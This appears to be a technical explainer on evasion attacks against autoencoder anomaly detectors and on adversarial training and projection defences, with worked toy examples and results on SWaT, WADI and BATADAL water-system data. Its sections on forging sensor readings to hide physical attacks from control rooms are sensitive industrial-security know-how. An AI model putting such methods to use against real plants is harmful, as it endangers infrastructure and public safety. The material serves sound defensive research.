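# Adversarial training of autoencoder anomaly detectors against attacks that lower reconstruction error

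## How an autoencoder raises an alarm and how an attacker avoids it

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not fit the pattern of normal data, such as a failing pump or an intrusion in network traffic. A common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal data rebuilds normal inputs well and tends to rebuild others badly, so a large reconstruction error can serve as an alarm. In an evasion attack, someone alters an anomalous input until the network rebuilds it well enough to avoid the alarm. A standard countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the altered inputs. This method was developed mainly for image classifiers and is harder to apply to anomaly detectors, mostly because their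 developers usually have no anomalies to alter.

### The reconstruction score and the threshold

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an input x into a code that holds fewer numbers than x, and the decoder turns the code back into something of the original size, written AE(x). The reconstruction error is the distance between the two:

err(x) = ||x − AE(x)||

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Many papers use the mean of the squared differences instead, which ranks inputs in the same order. Training adjusts the network's weights until the error is small on average over a set of normal examples.

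For example, suppose two gauges measure the water level in the same tank on a scale from 0 to 1, so in normal operation they nearly agree. The encoder averages the two readings into one number, and the decoder outputs that number twice. The autoencoder reconstructs (0.52, 0.50) as (0.51, 0.51), an error of 0.014. It reconstructs (0.80, 0.40) as (0.60, 0.60), and the larger error of 0.283 indicates that something is wrong with one of the gauges.

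The operator still has to choose the error threshold for raising an alarm, usually using only normal data held back from training. Suppose the operator records 20 clean pairs and sorts their errors. Sixteen are below 0.07, and the other four are 0.07, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13. The 95th percentile is the 19th value, 0.10. With the threshold there, one of the 20 clean pairs exceeds it, so the operator should expect false alarms on about 5% of normal inputs. Twenty pairs are too few to set a much lower false alarm rate. A 1% rate requires at least 100 clean examples and a 0.1% rate at least 1,000, and even then the threshold depends on one or two extreme values.

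Published detectors use variations of this method. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on the training data, which is a little risky because a network usually reconstructs its training examples better than new ones. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean of the normal errors plus a multiple of their standard deviation, for example 2.5. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), which studies a nuclear research reactor, tries thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentile and keeps the one that best separates normal profiles from known abnormal ones. Choosing the threshold this way requires labelled anomalies and fits it to anomalies that nobody has disguised. Labels may add little here anyway, since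 *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that percentiles of clean data alone can give similar performance to thresholds tuned on labels.

None of these rules guarantees a constant false-alarm rate. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors, kept one model and its test scores fixed and drew 100 smaller validation samples of each size. It concluded that a threshold set on benign data does not necessarily produce a stable number of false alarms. Retraining can also change the false-alarm rate at an old threshold by shifting the scores of normal data.

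A deeper weakness of the score is that an input can have low error without resembling any normal data. Suppose both gauges read 0.99 and the tank is about to overflow. The autoencoder returns (0.99, 0.99), so the error is zero and no alarm sounds, although no normal reading was ever near that level. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that there are always inputs arbitrarily far from the normal data that a linear autoencoder rebuilds perfectly. Such an autoencoder projects every input onto a flat surface through the data, here the diagonal on which the two gauges agree, and this surface extends beyond the data. The paper also reports the same behaviour in experiments with non-linear networks on tabular and image data, and points out that evasion attacks can exploit such regions. Low error therefore shows only that an input lies near the surface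 the network has learned.

### Counting false alarms

Every decision of a detector falls into one of four boxes. An alarm on an anomaly is a true positive (TP) and an alarm on a normal input is a false positive (FP). Silence on a normal input is a true negative (TN), and silence on an anomaly is a false negative (FN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- The true-positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of anomalies caught. Recall is another name for it.
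- The false-positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) is the share of alarms that are real.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) combines the two and is high only when both are.

Papers define "false alarm rate" differently, so it helps to check the definition before comparing figures. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that some authors define it as the FPR, some define it as the share of alarms that are false, and some put missed attacks in the numerator. Erbacher also found a survey that compares such figures as if they were the same quantity.

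Suppose a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% is run on 10,000 normal inputs and 100 anomalies. It raises 99 true alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision is just under 50% and its F1 is 0.66. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 99.0%. Accuracy is useless here because a detector that never raises an alarm would get one more decision right.

Real ratios are far more lopsided. If π is the share of inputs that are anomalous, then

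precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

and when π is tiny the FPR decides almost everything. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this through for a small computer installation with 100,000 loggable events a day, of which two are intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, the FPR has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000 there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are real, by which time, Axelsson expects, nobody is paying attention. The modern picture is not obviously better. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and colleagues at a working security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them were true attacks, or somewhere between two and thirteen.

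Industrial plants produce fewer decisions, but false alarms still add up. A monitor that scores the plant every thirty seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so an FPR of 1% gives about 29 false alarms a day and an FPR of 0.1% gives about three. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) describes its autoencoder's mean FPR of 0.0114 as relatively low, but that rate would give this monitor about 33 false alarms a day. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, therefore fixes the alarm rate first, at 0.1% for the headline results, then measures what fraction of disturbances each detector catches. Operators need this measure, called TPR at fixed FPR.

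Many papers report AUROC instead, which is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR traced by lowering the threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but most of the area comes from FPRs too high to tolerate in practice. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compares a neural network with a much simpler model for detecting software vulnerabilities. Their AUROCs were 0.984 and 0.986, but at an FPR of 2.9% the neural network caught 82% of vulnerabilities and the simpler model caught 96%. The same paper tested Kitsune, a network-intrusion detector built from an ensemble of autoencoders, on traffic from a botnet infection. Kitsune reached an AUROC of 0.968, against 0.998 for a simple rule that counts packets in ten-second windows.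 At an FPR of 0.1%, Kitsune missed about 12% of the malicious traffic and the packet counter missed 0.4%. An attack or a defence can change the TPR at a usable FPR while barely changing the AUROC.

### Walking an anomaly under the threshold

The standard attacks come from image classification. A classifier has a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network with weights θ gives input x a label other than the correct one, y. The gradient of the loss with respect to x tells the attacker which way to nudge each pixel to make the loss grow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step and moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

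x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any single feature may change. Even a small budget can change the output a lot, because the effects of changing many features add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output can change by as much as ε × m × n, and n may be in the thousands.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

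x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where Proj pulls any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can get. That is a finding about classifiers on two image datasets, and whether it holds for reconstruction error is a separate matter.

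To attack an autoencoder detector, replace the loss with the reconstruction error and flip the sign:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) − α · sign(∇ₓ err(x(t))) ]

The minus sign makes each step lower the error. With a plus sign, the same formula becomes a false-alarm attack, which raises the error of a normal input. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) covers both attacks with a single formula that multiplies the error by a label y, which is 1 for normal inputs and −1 for anomalies.

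In the tank example, an intruder has forged the second gauge so that the pair reads (0.80, 0.40), which puts the reconstruction error far above the threshold of 0.10. We assume the intruder can alter both readings, with a step size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.15. The error grows when the first reading rises or the second falls, so each step lowers the first and raises the second.

| Step | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 | Error | Alarm |
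|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.283 | yes |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.212 | yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.141 | yes |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.071 | no |

The autoencoder's output is (0.60, 0.60) throughout, so the attack moves the input towards its own reconstruction. In a real network the reconstruction also moves, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient at every step. The attack fails with any budget below about 0.13. With ε = 0.10, for example, the projection would have returned the third step to (0.70, 0.50) and the alarm would have stayed on. A single large step can also fail by overshooting. FGSM with ε = 0.30 crosses the diagonal and lands on (0.50, 0.70), where the error is 0.141.

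The gradient also doesn't account for the intruder's goal. If the intruder wanted the controller to overfill the tank, a forged reading of 0.55 may work less well than 0.40 did. This problem is harder with network packets and program files, because many small changes to their features don't correspond to any valid packet or program.

### What the attacker has to know

The gradient calculation above assumes access to the network's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by how much knowledge of the model they need. (NIST (2026), a draft successor, focuses on attacks on AI agents.) In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows some of this, perhaps the architecture but not the weights, or has similar data and knows which features the detector uses. In a black-box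 attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST notes that recent black-box methods often fool classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Querying an anomaly detector is riskier for the attacker, since every failed query may set off the alarm.

A transfer attack avoids the queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the real detector. This relies on both models making similar mistakes, which they often do.

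An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific defence. If the defender filters the autoencoder's input, for instance, the attacker lowers the reconstruction error of the filtered input. There is good reason to insist on testing defences against adaptive attacks. According to NIST's history of the field, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences by building an attack for each, after the original tests had used weaker attacks.

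All of these attacks change only the inputs to the trained model. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the training data, so that the model learns the wrong idea of what normal data looks like.

### Adversarial training without anomalies

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training for classifiers into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ||δ||∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training examples and labels, and the condition on δ limits every feature's change to ε. Read it from the inside out. For each example, find the perturbation within the budget that hurts the current model most; then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases. In practice PGD supplies an approximate inner maximum for each batch of examples, the optimiser takes a step on the perturbed inputs, alone or mixed with clean ones, and the cycle starts again with an attack on the updated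 model. (An adversarial autoencoder, despite its name, involves no such attack: it is an autoencoder in which a second network pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution.)

Adversarial training works for classifiers, up to a point. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or above, so the worst-case direction of the disturbance matters, not just its size. With PGD training, Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Against transfer attacks, the same networks scored above 95% on the digits and above 64% on CIFAR-10, so testing a defence only against transfer attacks overstates its robustness.

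The whole scheme depends on the label y in the formula. In digit classification, a slightly altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, so the developer knows the correct label for every perturbed example, and each digit class supplies examples that the other classes must exclude. But the developer of an autoencoder detector typically has only normal data, so, as Lo and colleagues note, y is always 1 during adversarial training. The inner attack can therefore only raise the error of normal inputs. Training includes the false-alarm attack but not the evasion attack, which lowers the error of anomalies.

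Substituting the reconstruction error into the formula shows how much can go wrong:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ||δ||∞ ≤ ε of ||(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)|| ]

A network that copied every input exactly would achieve zero loss on this objective and never raise an alarm. The short code is supposed to prevent that, but training still pushes the network toward copying. The forged pair (0.65, 0.55) lies within 0.05 of the normal pair (0.60, 0.60), so with ε = 0.05 this objective trains the network to reproduce it. The developer can instead train the network to return the clean original, so that (0.65, 0.55) should come back as (0.60, 0.60). The toy autoencoder already does that, and the forged pair still passes with an error of 0.071. A deep network has far more freedom in how it treats inputs away from the normal data, and training on perturbed normal examples may well improve that treatment,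 although the objective doesn't require it.

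## Water-treatment data and the limit on how far the error can fall

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, trained autoencoders on the normal operation of two water systems and then tried to disguise recorded attacks on those systems as normal readings. They considered adversarial training inapplicable here and instead proposed a defence that searches for the best reconstruction the decoder can produce. The mathematics behind this defence implies a limit on how far an attacker can lower the error. A looser version of the limit holds for ordinary autoencoders, which is a reason to think adversarial training might help after all.

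### Disguised attacks on two water systems

The SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) testbed is a multi-stage purification plant, and the WADI (Water Distribution) testbed is a network that supplies consumers. Researchers can carry out physical attacks on the equipment in both under controlled conditions, and the readings from the attack periods serve as the anomalies.

| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Features per input | 500 | 1,220 |
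| Training inputs | 496,791 | 1,048,571 |
| Test inputs | 449,910 | 127,792 |
| Anomalous share of test inputs | 11.97% | 5.99% |

Anomalies are much more common in these test sets than in a well-run plant, so precision and F1 are higher than they would be in operation. Even a detector that raises an alarm on every input gets an F1 score of 0.21 on SWaT and 0.11 on WADI.

Goodge and colleagues attacked the anomalies in two ways. The random attack, which needs only the detector's scores, adds a random vector to the input and keeps the change if the reconstruction error falls; otherwise it tries another vector. The gradient attack, which needs the network's weights, repeats the FGSM step with its sign flipped. They compared detection results on the original test set and the two attacked versions, using AUROC as well as precision, recall and F1 at several thresholds. Since only the anomalies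 change, the FPR at each threshold stays the same, and the only harm is that the detector misses more anomalies.

The autoencoder was vulnerable, especially to the gradient attack, as expected from the geometry. In 500 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random step typically changes the error only about 4% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. With WADI's 1,220 features, the figure is about 3%.

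The gradient attack also gives the attacker more power than an intruder who controls only a few sensors would have. A sign step changes nearly every feature at once, which at a real plant would mean forging nearly every reading in the data.

Goodge and colleagues argue against adversarial training because it needs the correct label for every attacked example, whereas an unsupervised detector has no labels and encounters no anomalies until it is in use. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, similarly reports that common defences for classifiers are not very effective for anomaly detectors. Goodge and colleagues' argument is sound for attacked anomalies, but it doesn't rule out training on attacked normal data. Lo and colleagues later did this, and also objected that Goodge and colleagues had tested only perturbed anomalies.

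### Searching for the nearest output

The alternative that Goodge and colleagues propose, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), leaves the training alone and changes how the detector scores an input. An encoder can be unstable: a small change to the input may produce quite a different code, and an attacker can look for changes that happen to produce a good one. APAE treats the encoder's code as a first guess and improves it by gradient descent:

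z(t+1) = z(t) − α · ∇_z ||x − Dec(z(t))||²

Here z is the code, Dec is the decoder and α is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose normal data lie on the horizontal axis between 0 and 10, and the decoder turns a code z into the point (z, 0). For an anomaly at (3, 1), the best code is 3, but the encoder gives 3.6. The reconstruction (3.6, 0) has an error of 1.17. With α = 0.25, the next three codes are 3.3, 3.15 and 3.075, and the error falls to 1.04, 1.01 and 1.003. The error approaches 1, the distance from (3, 1) to (3, 0), which is the smallest error any code can give.

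Mathematicians call this nearest point the projection of the input. Let M be the set of all points the decoder can produce, and let f(x) be the point of M nearest to x. The error err(x) = ||x − f(x)|| is then the distance from x to M. Suppose an attacker moves x to y, a distance of at most ε. Then

err(x) ≤ ||x − f(y)|| ≤ ||x − y|| + ||y − f(y)|| ≤ ε + err(y)

The first inequality holds because f(y) is in M, and nothing in M is closer to x than f(x). The second is the triangle inequality, since going from x to f(y) through y can't be shorter than going directly. So err(y) is at least err(x) − ε. Swapping x and y shows that err(y) is also at most err(x) + ε, which limits false-alarm attacks.

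With a threshold of 0.2, the attacker therefore has to move the anomaly at (3, 1) by at least 0.8, and moving it straight down to (3, 0.2) is enough. The tank detector that averages two gauges is also a projection, onto the diagonal, and it follows the same rule. The intruder moved the forged pair a distance of 0.212, and the error fell by 0.212. Projection keeps the error from falling by more than the distance the attacker moves the point, but it doesn't stop evasion attacks. An anomaly is hard to disguise only if its error starts far above the threshold.

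This limit uses Euclidean distance, but FGSM and PGD budgets usually restrict each feature separately. Changing all 500 SWaT features by 0.01 moves the input by 0.01 × √500, or 0.22, and changing all 1,220 WADI features by the same amount moves it by 0.35. In SWaT, the attacker can lower the error by the full 0.22 if it is spread evenly over all 500 features, but only by about 0.01 if it is all in one gauge, because changing the other features doesn't help. For the same total error, an attack that disturbs the whole plant slightly is therefore much easier to disguise than one that shows up strongly in one place.

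### Where APAE departs from the proof

The proof assumes exact projection, which APAE only approximates. The outputs of a deep decoder form a complicated curved surface, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. If the search always ended within η of the smallest possible error, the limit would be ε + η, but nothing guarantees that η is small for a deep decoder.

The search can also lower the reconstruction error of anomalies. The best code gives an error equal to or lower than that of the encoder's code, so at the same threshold the projection misses every anomaly that the plain autoencoder misses, though it might raise fewer false alarms. The defence can catch more attacks only if the errors of normal data also fall far enough for the operator to set a usefully lower threshold.

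APAE also rescales the errors. Some features are always harder to reconstruct than others, whether or not anything is wrong, and they can dominate the total. APAE therefore divides each feature's error J by its usual size:

weighted error = J / (c + median J)

The constant c, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ depending on the dataset, prevents division by zero. Suppose the median error is 0.09 for a flow meter and 0.001 for a tank level. During an attack on the tank, the flow error is 0.10 and the level error is 0.02. The raw error is larger for the flow meter, but with c = 0.0001, the weighted error is larger for the tank level, at 18 compared with 1.1.

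Goodge and colleagues recommend the weighting for accuracy and acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily improve robustness by itself. It may even reduce robustness, because the division that magnifies a suspicious tank level also magnifies the attacker's changes to it. Here, a change of 0.001 in the level's error changes its weighted error by 0.9. The limit of ε no longer applies to the score the operator sees, and a false-alarm attack could exploit this by slightly changing the features with the smallest usual errors.

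An attacker who knows about APAE also has to deal with its search, because computing gradients through many rounds of gradient descent is awkward. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) therefore tests APAE with BPDA, an adaptive attack that runs the defence unchanged but substitutes a simpler function when computing gradients. The paper's own method largely outperformed APAE under every attack tried, but the test used images of industrial products.

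An even simpler attack works against a projection, so using a search that is hard to differentiate provides little defence. At the nearest output, a tiny change in the code has almost no effect on the error, so the attacker can ignore how the search got there. The attacker only needs to move the input slightly towards the final reconstruction and run the search again.

### Steep and smooth autoencoders

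An ordinary autoencoder does no such search, so its error can fall faster than the input moves. How much faster depends on its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs:

||AE(x) − AE(y)|| ≤ L · ||x − y||

For an input x that the attacker moves to y, at most ε away, the triangle inequality now gives

|err(x) − err(y)| ≤ ||(x − AE(x)) − (y − AE(y))|| ≤ ||x − y|| + ||AE(x) − AE(y)|| ≤ (1 + L) · ε

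The input can approach its reconstruction by ε, and meanwhile the reconstruction can approach the input by L × ε.

With L = 9, moving the anomaly at (3, 1) by only 0.08 might be enough to lower its error to 0.2. Suppose the network reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 0) but reconstructs (3, 0.92) as (3, 0.72). Moving the input down by 0.08 then moves the output up by 0.72, and the detector no longer raises an alarm. If all the training points lie on the axis, nothing in the training data prevents this.

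This is the argument for smoothing the network. Adversarial training on normal data penalises reconstructions that change a lot when the input changes slightly, so it should reduce the stretching near normal data. But the attacker's path starts at the anomaly. If training perturbs points on the axis by up to 0.1, it directly constrains the network only within 0.1 of the axis, and the jump in the example happens above 0.9. Any benefit there has to come from how the network generalises.

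Smoothing can lower the guaranteed limit only to about 2ε, because a useful detector has to reproduce normal points that are far apart as outputs that are about equally far apart, so L can't fall much below 1. A network that outputs the same point for every input has L = 0, but it is useless unless all normal data sit near that point. The limit can also be higher than necessary. For projection onto a straight line, L = 1 and the limit is 2ε, but the projection proof shows that the error changes by at most ε. When L is large, a short path under the threshold may exist, but an attacker won't necessarily find it.

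### Anomalies that need no disguise

All these limits are on how quickly the score changes, and a score that changes slowly can still be completely wrong. In the example, the point (100, 0) lies 90 units beyond the normal data, but its error is zero even without any perturbation because it is on the axis. An intruder could also put the anomaly at (100, 0.1) and stay below the threshold.

The proof by Bouman and Heskes that linear autoencoders always have such points starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat surface that best fits the data and reconstructs an input by projecting it onto that surface. PCA returns any point on the surface unchanged, and the surface has no edge. We can therefore project a normal point on the outer boundary of the data onto the surface and keep moving it outwards along the surface, so that its distance to every training point grows without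 limit while the error stays at zero. In the example, this means starting at (10, 0) and moving right. A linear autoencoder with the best possible weights uses the same surface as PCA, so it fails in the same way.

Most practical autoencoders are non-linear, and the evidence for them is weaker but still worrying. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes extend the proof to a small ReLU network with data along a diagonal line. Their evidence for larger networks is experimental. A plausible explanation is that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one. In one test, they trained a small ReLU network on 100 points from a single bell-shaped cluster and found a region well outside the cluster with lower error than much of the cluster. Sigmoid units, which level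 off for extreme inputs, did better outside the data, but a sigmoid network trained on two separate clusters left a band of low error between them.

Their most striking example uses handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on images of 4, 5 and 7 with a code of just two numbers, then searched outside the normal range of codes for ones with low error. One of these decoded to an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. (The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but pixel values between 0 and 1 can't give a mean of 8.47, so these are probably sums.) When 0 and 1 were the normal digits, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, against 1.61 for the best training image. Simple copying can't explain these low errors, because the code was too short for the networks to copy every input.

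The failure appeared only with some choices of digits and some random starting weights, and sometimes it came and went from one round of training to the next. A developer who has only normal data can't reliably tell whether a given network will miss future anomalies. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend searching for regions where the network reconstructs anomalies well before relying on it as a detector. They suggest running PGD on the code when it has too many dimensions to map by eye. This search can accept any anomaly, however far it is from the data, whereas an evasion attack starts with a particular anomaly and has a budget for changing it. An intruder with some choice about what to do to the plant may have the same freedom as the search.

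The projection proof does not depend on the shape of M, which suggests a partial remedy. If the detector accepts only codes between 0 and 10, M shrinks to the stretch of the axis where the data lie. The error at (100, 0) rises to 90, the error at (3, 1) is still 1, and an attacker who moves an input by ε still gains at most ε. Gaps inside the data remain a problem. If normal readings cluster between 0 and 2 and between 8 and 10, the point (5, 0) still has zero error, and a code of many numbers can have many such gaps.

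### The same limit in a flow-matching detector

A newer detector comes with a robustness proof of its own. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, introduce Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching (TCCM). It borrows from flow matching, a way of training generative models in which a network learns the velocities that carry one set of points to another. TCCM's network f learns to point from each normal input x back to the origin, so its target output is −x. The network also receives a time t between 0 and 1, although the target is the same at every time. The anomaly score is the distance by which the network misses its target, by default at t = 1:

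score(x) = ||f(x, 1) + x||

If f has Lipschitz constant L, a change of size ε alters this score by at most (L + 1) × ε.

TCCM has the same limit as an autoencoder, because its score becomes ||x − AE(x)|| if we write AE(x) = −f(x, 1). Li and colleagues argue, from a comparison with a time-conditioned autoencoder, that TCCM learns something other than a reconstruction, but the limit applies either way. Copying the input is a real concern because TCCM has hidden layers of 256 units, whereas an autoencoder has a deliberately short code. A network that learned f(x, t) = −x for every input would have perfect training loss, satisfy the guarantee and give every anomaly a score of zero. Li and colleagues report that TCCM avoids such solutions in practice.

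The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of L, which the proposition does not specify. Every network made of ordinary layers and ReLU units has some finite L, including a ReLU autoencoder that nobody has tried to make robust. If each of three layers can stretch distances fivefold, we can conclude only that L is at most 125, and a change of 0.01 in the input might move the score by as much as 1.26. Li and colleagues mention ways to keep L small, including spectral normalisation, which caps how far each layer can stretch its input. With a cap of 1 per layer, the score could move by at most 2ε. An operator would want to know the bound on L, because both networks could be called "provably robust".

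Li and colleagues also prove that anomalies score higher than normal inputs on average when both come from Gaussian mixtures (sets of bell-shaped clusters) with different centres. The proof assumes that the network fits normal data up to some random noise and fits anomalies badly, but the second assumption may not hold for points like (100, 0).

TCCM has a practical advantage over APAE because it needs only one pass through the network per input, while APAE has to run a search for each one. TCCM scored a dataset of 299,285 inputs with 500 features each in 1.5 seconds. It also had the best average AUROC rank, 5.7, among 45 detectors on 47 benchmark datasets, but those tests did not involve an attacker.

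A guarantee about small changes doesn't help detect anomalies that already score low. With handwritten 1s as normal data and 7s as anomalies, TCCM's AUROC was 0.76 without any attack, so many 7s scored lower than some 1s.

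## Attacks built without the detector: water networks and internet traffic

Goodge and colleagues' attacks used the detector's scores or its gradients, and a real intruder may have neither. But an intruder who can record normal data can train a separate model on it. In experiments on water systems, such a model was enough to hide more than half of the attack readings that an autoencoder would otherwise have caught. Results for network traffic are harder to interpret, because the altered data may not be traffic a computer could send, or may no longer do any damage.

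### Forging readings on their way to the detector

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies an intruder who has already tampered with a water system and wants to hide this from the control room. Local controllers run the pumps and valves and send their sensor readings to a central computer, which feeds them to the detector. The intruder alters the readings on their way to the central computer. This doesn't undo the damage, because the altered readings don't affect how the controllers run the pumps and valves.

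The target was an autoencoder that two of the researchers had designed earlier. It raises an alarm when the mean squared error, averaged over the last few readings, passes the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. They tested it on 82 WADI sensors and on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors. Before any forging, its recall was 0.68 on WADI and 0.60 on BATADAL, both at an FPR of about 1%. Only the anomalies change, so the FPR stays the same, as in Goodge and colleagues' tests.

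Erba and colleagues compared three ways of forging the reports:

- In a replay attack, the intruder sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day.
- In a query attack, the intruder has a copy of the detector and looks for replacement readings, within each sensor's usual range, that bring the error below the threshold.
- In an autoencoder attack, the intruder knows only that the detector works by reconstruction. The intruder trains a separate autoencoder on recorded normal reports, then sends that network's reconstruction of each anomalous reading instead of the reading itself.

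The tank with two gauges shows why the autoencoder attack can work. An intruder's network trained on normal data from the tank learns that the gauges agree, so it turns the suspicious pair (0.80, 0.40) into (0.60, 0.60). The operator's detector has learned the same rule from the same tank, so it reconstructs (0.60, 0.60) perfectly. Most transfer attacks follow the gradient of a substitute model to alter the input, but here the intruder uses the substitute's output directly as the altered input.

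On WADI, the recall after each attack depended on how many sensors the intruder could alter:

| Sensors altered | Replay attack | Query attack | Autoencoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those on one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Altering only four sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 with the query attack and to 0.27 with the autoencoder attack. Erba and colleagues helped the attacker here by picking the sensors that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often, but the query attack worked just as well when the intruder was limited to the sensors on one controller. Such limits weakened the autoencoder attack more, and recall did not fall below 0.45 when the intruder could also read only that controller's sensors. Altering a few sensors was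 less effective on BATADAL, where changing four of the 43 left recall at 0.35 after the query attack and 0.49 after the autoencoder attack.

Replay works almost perfectly when the intruder controls every sensor, because the detector then receives data from a real normal day. With partial control, replay can make the attack easier to detect. Suppose the tank is about to overflow and both gauges read 0.99. The toy detector misses this because the gauges agree. If the intruder replays yesterday's 0.50 on one gauge, the pair becomes (0.99, 0.50), the error rises to 0.346 and the alarm sounds. The same thing happened on BATADAL, where replaying 25 of the 43 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises recall whenever the intruder controls less than 95% of the sensors. Their WADI figures don't quite support this, since replaying four sensors lowered recall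 to 0.44, but replay was still far less effective than the query attack.

The autoencoder attack doesn't need much data either. On BATADAL it reduced recall to 0.14 with all the normal data and to 0.22 with only 5% of it. On WADI, an intruder with a quarter of the data did slightly better than one with all of it, reducing recall to 0.24 instead of 0.31, perhaps because the smaller sample led to a network that generalised better. (For 5% of the WADI data, the paper gives both 0.24 and 0.50.)

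The same forged BATADAL readings also worked against other kinds of detector. When the intruder controlled all the sensors, the recall of an LSTM, a network that processes readings in sequence, fell from 0.63 to 0.12. The recall of a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, fell from 0.67 to 0.18. When the intruder controlled four sensors, recall was 0.38 for the LSTM and 0.50 for the convolutional network. All three detectors learned the same physical relationships, and the forged readings are consistent with them, so a plant can't rely on an unusual architecture for protection, at least if the intruder can record its normal data.

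Erba and colleagues limit how many sensors the intruder can alter, but not how far each reading can move within its normal range. If every reading ranges from 0 to 1, changing four of them can move the input a Euclidean distance of up to 2. The limits on how fast the error can fall offer little protection against moves that large. Erba and colleagues also considered adversarial training inapplicable, for the same reason as Goodge and colleagues. Even training on perturbed normal data might not help much, because training against small changes to every sensor prepares a detector poorly for large changes to four.

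The researchers also ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they were undisguised, and none when the researchers disguised them by simulating either a query attack or an autoencoder attack on all the sensors. The sample is small, and the detector raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation. But the test shows that an attacker can forge readings as fast as a running plant produces them, since the autoencoder attack took about 5 milliseconds per reading.

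### When the controller reads the forged value too

Kravchik and Shabtai reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019). They assume an intruder who has tampered with the sensors but doesn't control the network, so the controller and the detector receive the same forged reading. Here the false reading itself causes the damage. For example, if a sensor reports that a tank is fuller than it is, the controller lets it run dry. The reading must therefore be false enough to make the controller act wrongly but plausible enough that the detector doesn't flag it.

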